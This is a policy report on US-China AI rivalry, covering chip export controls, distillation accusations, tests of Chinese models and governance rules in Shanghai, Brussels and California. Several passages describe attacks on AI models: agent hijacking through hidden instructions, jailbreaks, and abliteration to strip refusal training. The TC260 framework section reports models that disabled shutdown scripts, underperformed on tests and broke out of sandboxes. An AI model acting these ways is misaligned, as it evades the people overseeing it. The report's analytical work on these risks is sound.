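The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule will move computing power from Chinese users to others at little cost to Nvidia.

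Licensed H200 sales have relieved China's chip shortage much less than their critics feared. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

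In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into mainland China. Their combined computing power is nearly 800 times the threshold for the new rental rule. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to Mint. The prices suggest that Chinese companies would buy more if their government allowed it.

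China's own factories cannot yet fill the gap, although good figures are scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. That estimate is old and came from an official defending the controls. Sen reports that American limits on memory and chip-making equipment still hold back Chinese production.

The export controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but how much they have slowed the progress of Chinese models is less clear. The best Chinese models are still less than a year behind the leading ones, despite the large gap in computing power. The shortage may limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than it limits the quality of their best models.

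### China's countermeasures

China's strongest response has been to restrict mineral exports. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its limits on equipment and memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military hardware. In late 2025 it added controls on rare earths. China does 91% of the world's rare-earth refining and makes 94% of rare-earth magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

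Both governments then backed down. China paused the rare-earth controls after a month, and around the same time the United States suspended its extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries. China also suspended its ban on the three minerals for a year.

The November 2026 rule tested this truce. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The pause on rare-earth controls lasts until 10 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient but had "many options", according to the Hindustan Times. Both pauses end before the February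 deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies, so Beijing can wait and see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

China's refusal of Nvidia's chips is partly a countermeasure, though it also serves the country's industrial policy. Beijing says it is concerned about depending on American technology. That concern seems reasonable given how often Washington changed its chip export rules in 2025, even if the refusal leaves Chinese developers short of chips for now.

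### Whether the controls make safety easier

Supporters argue that the controls preserve America's lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". In the race model, a developer with a larger lead can be more cautious. The evidence on chip scarcity supports the claim that the controls slow a rival down, but there is much less evidence that American companies use the lead to be careful. Anthropic's training delay is an example from only one company.

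BIS lists dangers that come from what a hostile state might do with advanced AI, such as developing better weapons, spying through computer networks and spreading disinformation. The government does not justify the rule as a way to gain time for safety. A Chinese official reading the list would find little about risks the two countries share.

Supporters also say that controls give Washington leverage in talks. They have, but so far Washington has used that leverage to get trade concessions. It suspended the Entity List extension as part of the truce that eased the rare-earth controls. There is no public case of the United States loosening chip controls in return for a promise about AI safety, and Congress might not allow it. Moolenaar also said in his statement that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If Washington rules out ever selling those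 chips to China, it cannot use access to them as leverage.

Critics say the controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips. Jensen Huang argued when he ran Nvidia that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. Shay Boloor, a strategist at Futurum Equities, told Benzinga that Chinese suppliers gain a captive market and a stronger reason to replace foreign technology. This is plausible, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022 and made it a central aim of its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan. When Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing kept most of them out. Loosening the controls has not stopped the push for self-reliance, though a more dependable offer might have slowed it.

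The claim about trust is harder to test. Critics think the controls convince Beijing that American talk of AI safety is a cover for containment, and Chinese public statements fit this view. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", and reports that the scholar Chen Hong attributed the rule to "technological containment", domestic politics and power struggles between departments. State media had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown on similar grounds. But Chinese officials have an obvious reason to make this complaint whether or not they believe it, and nobody knows whether they would cooperate more on safety if the controls were lifted.

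Critics also worry that export controls could make a future AI agreement harder to verify. Large training runs need many advanced chips, so each side might one day check what the other is doing by counting or monitoring chips. This would be harder if China ran its AI on domestic chips whose numbers and design outsiders did not know. China is shifting to domestic chips, but the harm to verification is still hypothetical because no such inspection scheme exists. However, the rivalry has already made such a scheme harder to build. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip could contain tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Such features might help verify an agreement, but Beijing would have to trust that Washington could not misuse them.

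### Chips in the AI talks

China has brought the controls into official AI talks since the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, when its delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China took the same approach in October 2026, after Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The Commerce Ministry demanded an end to the restrictions and, in the same statement, urged the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

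American officials seem to prefer to keep export controls separate from cooperation on AI, but the Treasury is involved in both. The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips were still in dispute at that meeting. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told her that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or export controls.

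The dispute did not stop the two leaders from discussing AI. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and in the same interview he said that remote access to chips "has been curtailed", according to Mint. This is some evidence that chip controls don't make all cooperation impossible. But the agreement he described sets neither side back in the AI race. A deal that limited training or let inspectors into data centres would be a much harder test of cooperation, since each government would have to show a rival how much computing power it has.

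## Access to models across the border

Chip controls do little to stop AI models from crossing the border. American companies build products on Chinese models, and people in China use American models that their developers refuse to sell there. American companies and agencies also accuse Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models. In all these cases, the models' abilities cross the border more easily than their safeguards do.

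### Chinese models in Western products

Nobody has a good count of how many Western companies use Chinese open-weight models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But one download can serve millions of customers or none. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP concluded in November 2026 that American companies already used Chinese models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing its origin. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder.

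The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also runs filters and account checks around it. An open-weight model that someone runs on their own computers has only the refusal training, which they can remove. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

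A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch. The committees compare this problem with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Models would be harder to find than that equipment, which was in known places, because copies can be anywhere and derived models may not carry the original's name.

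In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A closed model would not necessarily have prevented the breaches, since criminals misuse those too, but the company that runs a closed model can cancel an access key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that used a stolen key to carry out attacks with Claude for about three weeks.

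Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the agents that attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. A company under attack may not want to depend on a service whose filters can misclassify its defensive work as hacking.

As a compromise, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let vetted security partners examine the model during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This shows that a Chinese developer can treat a release as a safety decision. But two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare, and better safeguards don't stop people who remove them.

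### American tests of Chinese models

For its first big evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The models differed much more in security. When CAISI combined malicious requests with a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%.

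CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 that month, the model's safeguards did not block this kind of work either.

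The most worrying results concern GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude and has a commercial interest in that comparison. They also acknowledged that GLM-5.3's skills could help people secure their systems.

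CAISI's possible political bias matters for these tests too. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Its DeepSeek evaluation also measured how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. This is fair to test, but a Chinese reader could reasonably ask whether anyone also tests American models for American narratives.

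GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 percentage points on CAISI's private software test but by only six on a well-known public one. If GLM-5.2 was tuned to public tests, that could explain why the gaps differ, but outsiders cannot check whether the private test suits American models for some other reason.

The safeguard tests also compare models under different conditions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's online service may have, but tested the American models with their filters on. This is the right way to compare the options open to a criminal, but it may understate how safe Z.ai's own service is.

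Still, CAISI took some care to be fair to GLM-5.2. It reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, and it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 test also reduces the concern about bias a little, although Britain is an American ally. The best protection against bias may be that the weights are public, so a Chinese laboratory that distrusts CAISI can repeat the public tests on GLM-5.2. It cannot check the American models' results in the same way, because CAISI measured their full abilities on versions with the filters switched off, which the public cannot get.

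### American models in China

American developers try to keep their best models out of China. OpenAI began blocking Chinese traffic to its service for software developers in July 2024. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, citing national security (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based.

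In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, but later reversed the decision. Such a ban is much broader than one on Chinese-owned customers because it also shuts out people from allied countries, including researchers who might test the models for dangers.

The company bans fail to keep out many users in China. Resellers known as "transfer stations" open accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards and sell access to customers there. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans an account, another takes its place.

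Some people in China apparently use Claude without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing something similar. One of Moonshot's users, whom Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance video of a single person. According to Anthropic, the requests DeepSeek relayed included live login details for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, Chinese companies sent their customers' secrets to an American company that both governments consider strategically important, which gives Beijing its own reasons to want the practice stopped.

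### What distillation is

Distillation needs two models: a teacher, which produces answers, and a student, which learns from them. The developer sends the teacher many questions and records its answers as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training then adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. For a question x and an answer y₁, y₂, … yₙ, it tries to minimise

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

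where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The penalty for a token is about 3.0 if the student gave it a 5% chance, and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance.

The student learns more if the teacher's answers include step-by-step reasoning, because the student can then imitate how the teacher reached them. Developers can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice tasks. The method is legal and common, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

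### The allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In September it described campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million (May to July) |
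| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count found |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count found |

The September figures cover different periods, so they don't give a reliable ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

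The Alibaba figure also grew quickly. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are right, either the traffic more than tripled after early June or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

OpenAI made similar complaints. In a letter to the House China committee on 12 February, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also said Chinese companies used third-party services to get around its access restrictions.

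The US government backed the companies on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than ordering them.

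### What the accused say, and what outsiders can check

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the February allegations. The Chinese government has rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

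Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model. These complaints about double standards are fair, but they don't rebut the charge of using fake accounts and stolen cards.

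Outsiders can check very little of this because only Anthropic and its partners hold the records. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other records of the requests. It says that some records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. The records are much better evidence of who sent a request than of what happened to the answer. However, some companies allegedly used Claude to write the training software itself, which would be strong evidence of intent.

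Some dates in the government's advisory conflict with the public record. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Later updates to the DeepSeek models might explain why the two are listed, but those updates would fall outside the period the agencies give.

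The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In its September report, Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and says that Z.ai tried Fable and gave up. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the agencies have evidence that Anthropic lacks or did not publish.

Chinese companies probably distilled American models at scale, given the number of separate accusers and the detail they provide. How much it helped them is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure what distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution thinks distillation may partly explain how Chinese companies get close to the American frontier with far less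 computing power, but the public evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

The main safety concern is that distillation copies a model's skills without its safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over.

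Strong safeguards can make copying harder. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models were less protected. So one American developer's precautions may achieve little if its competitors' models have similar skills and weaker safeguards.

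### Accusations of state hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made the main decisions. China denied involvement. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could use to check its account.

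A month earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The accusation concerned conventional hacking rather than AI, but it helps explain why Beijing does not accept American companies or agencies as neutral judges. The NSA is also one of the three agencies behind the distillation advisory.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every kind of attacker it investigated, from governments to lone individuals, use the methods from the 2025 campaign. One of these attackers was a Russian espionage group whose software rebuilt itself when security products detected it. Anyone can now download tools that automate much of the process.

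### How the disputes affect safety work

Distrust over copying makes it harder for Chinese and American researchers to test each other's models. CAISI can examine Chinese models because it can download them, but a Chinese safety institute can't download Claude. If the institute bought access through a reseller, its testing would look much like distillation, since both involve large numbers of repetitive requests from unusual accounts.

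The American agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or to switch those users to a weaker model without telling them. An institute mistaken for a distiller could publish wrong conclusions about an American model's dangers and never find out why they were wrong. Approved test accounts would solve this, but a developer would have to trust that the institute would not pass the answers to Chinese companies.

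Companies also reveal less about how their models reason. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful for training. But hiding the full reasoning makes independent checks harder, because outside researchers can use it to notice when a model is planning to deceive someone or break a rule.

China may also restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered doing so. That would keep some dangerous capabilities from criminals abroad, but it would also end CAISI's easy access to the models it most wants to test.

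Neither government gains when a criminal gang gets a model that can break into banks. Chinese, American and Korean banks run software with many of the same flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests a modest form of cooperation in which developers in both countries could warn software makers before releasing a model with strong hacking skills. They could share the flaws the model found without handing over the model or explaining how they trained it.

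## What China and Western governments require of AI developers

An agreement between Washington and Beijing on dangerous AI models would work only if each government could make its own companies follow it. The planned channel for incident warnings helps only after something has gone wrong. So Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin in November 2026 that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

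China and Western governments have very different rules for AI developers. China makes companies register public AI services and assess their security before launch, focusing mostly on content. The European Union and California make developers of the largest models assess catastrophic risks and disclose how they manage them. The US federal government relies mainly on existing laws and voluntary commitments.

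### What Chinese law requires

China regulates AI through separate measures. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* lists rules on recommendation algorithms from 2022, on synthetic voices and faces from early 2023, on generative AI from August 2023, and on labels for AI-generated content from September 2025.

China regulates AI developers mainly through registration. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm and a security assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard that sets out what companies should test in generative AI before launch. Under the standard, companies should also keep monitoring the service after launch and separate the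 computers that train a model from those that serve customers, so that fewer people can access the model.

In 2025 the regulator ran a national enforcement campaign that began with unregistered models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year's Chinese AI rules. By June, platforms working with the regulator's Shanghai branch had taken more than 2,700 offending AI agents offline. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* reports that since January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law has let authorities fine a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for security failures with especially severe consequences. They can fine the people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan.

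Chinese and Western requirements for AI developers are most similar on labelling. Chinese services must put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks, and California requires hidden marks in images, audio and video from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026. Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) describes the December 2025 draft, which would have required companies to watch for signs of extreme distress or addiction, remind users to take a break after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. A company would have had to assess its service's security at launch, after major technical changes, and on reaching 1 million registered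 or 100,000 monthly users. The draft would also have required all output to conform to "core socialist values", so the same assessment would have covered the safety of minors and conformity with party ideology.

China's system can delay a launch. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Few Western governments have shown that they could do the same. But the rules apply to services offered to the public, so they largely exclude models that a company is still testing internally. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a safety exercise, not after a release.

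### Chinese guidance on loss of control

The Chinese documents that deal most directly with loss of control are guidance, not law. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee, writes it under the CAC's direction and has updated it every September since 2024.

The first version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

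*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the remedies in version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. The framework is much weaker on open-weight models. It warns that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but recommends only a more careful assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

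TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future scenario. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to carry on with a task, and of others that detected they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds like the Hugging Face attack. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of this process.

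Version 3.0 is also fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It lists the familiar weaknesses of open models' safeguards, but says that outsiders can hardly audit a closed model's safeguards. It still calls innovation the "first priority".

None of this guidance binds companies yet. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and rules faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0 of the framework, and some of those standards, on labelling, were in force within a year of the framework's release. Guidance on loss of control may become binding in the same way. In a May 2026 policy, the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent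 safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

China still has to build much of the testing that such a standard would need. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said in September 2026 that regular professional tests of safety guardrails, and for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, were lacking and urgently needed (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same state radio report, a researcher who works on the framework described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Many Western safety advocates ask for a similar system.

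### What Europe and the American states require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the duties are lighter for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and names four risks that every signatory must examine: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

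California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which is an advantage over rules that begin at release. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

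At the federal level, leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. According to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, the framework's safety measures include "the ability to shut down, modify, or have human intervention into systems". China's advice on circuit breakers is nearly the same and has about the same legal force.

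The Western laws decide which models are dangerous mostly by the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro falls just under the European threshold and GPT-5 falls under the Californian one. The Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and OpenAI publishes safety reports anyway. Relying on computation is still a serious weakness, because the laws will tend to miss developers who get good results with less of it, as Chinese developers have had to learn to do.

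California's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, nearly five times what Z.ai earned in 2025. Even if Z.ai's GLM-5.3 passed the compute threshold, the company could therefore be exempt from those duties, despite the model's hacking ability.

### One model in three cities

Suppose a large Chinese company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and offers it as a chatbot in Shanghai, Brussels and San Francisco. The model is big enough, and the company rich enough, for the strictest rules to apply in all three places.

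| | Shanghai | Brussels | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Content, training data and security, before launch | Systemic risks, including by simulated attack | Whatever the company's own safety framework promises |
| Report to the authorities | Algorithm filing and security assessment before launch; security incidents | Notice that the model passed the compute threshold; serious incidents | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents |
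| Publish | Basic information about the service; labels on its output | Summary of training data; marks on output | Safety framework; report on the model with a summary of its risk assessments; marks on output |
| Power over the launch | Regulator can hold it up | No prior approval, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | No prior approval; fines afterwards |

The company can reuse little of this work. A chatbot that talked freely about Chinese politics but refused to help with pathogens would probably fail in Shanghai and do better in Brussels. One that avoided politics but helped users exploit software flaws might do better in Shanghai and fail in Brussels. In San Francisco, the outcome would depend on what the company had promised in its framework, so a vague framework would be easier to comply with than a strict one. However, a company that follows the EU's code would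 send Brussels a report on the model's risks before release, and could take most of its Californian report from that.

The company may also need permission to export its models. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on advanced AI models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters trained on "important data", and models that rank in the world's top ten. Deploying such a model abroad would count as an export. Open-source technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". While the ministry considers comments on the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese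 AI* (2026).

If that is the aim, the exemption is odd, because a criminal abroad can misuse public weights more easily than a closed service. The proposal makes more sense as a way to protect valuable technology. But it would give Beijing a register of companies that send powerful models abroad, and no Western government has a similar list.

### What companies do beyond the law

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and research frontier safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that five more companies had joined by July 2025. That month, CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, released a new version of the commitments. The new version added a promise to take part in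 international dialogue on safety and to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but it didn't define the "frontier" risks that signatories should prevent. The organisers published summaries of 43 ways companies were keeping the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any one company does.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published that same month, is much more specific. It covers cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. It sets red lines that a model must not cross and earlier warning signs that should prompt a developer to act. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models for evidence that they had reached either. A Western safety researcher would recognise nearly everything in the document.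 However, it is a guideline from a research group and a state-backed laboratory, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba do not have to follow it.

Western companies publish more about dangerous capabilities than Chinese companies do. In 2023 and 2024, the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini described attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities before release. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese developer Baichuan reported testing its model's abilities and alignment in the same period, but did not report testing for dangerous capabilities. They also found that Tencent cited American tests for dangerous capabilities in a white paper, so Chinese companies knew about them.

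This comparison is more than two years old, and practice has changed since. Z.ai, which had signed international safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. Two outside evaluators, CAISI and the UK's AISI, have also published more detailed results on the dangers of several Chinese models than most Chinese rules require of the developers. A Western company's report deserves some scepticism too, since the company chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish, though readers can at least see what the company says it tested.

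### Where the documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to know which topics American and Chinese officials could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, draft laws, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion.

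| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Poor robustness; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
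| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or compute; liability; trial schemes |

Chinese and American documents overlapped most on low-stakes matters that few governments would oppose, such as making systems reliable and meeting with experts. Among dangerous capabilities, both sides were concerned about chemical weapons and malware, but persuasion, self-replication and evading human control came up much more in the American documents. The two sides agreed least about risk assessments and disclosure, which are now the core of California's law.

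The study also relies on different kinds of sources for each country. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The study therefore partly compares what an American president ordered with what Chinese companies wrote about themselves. The researchers acknowledge relying heavily on Biden's order and expect some continuity in American policy. That was a reasonable expectation for chip controls and talks with Beijing, but less so for federal safety duties.

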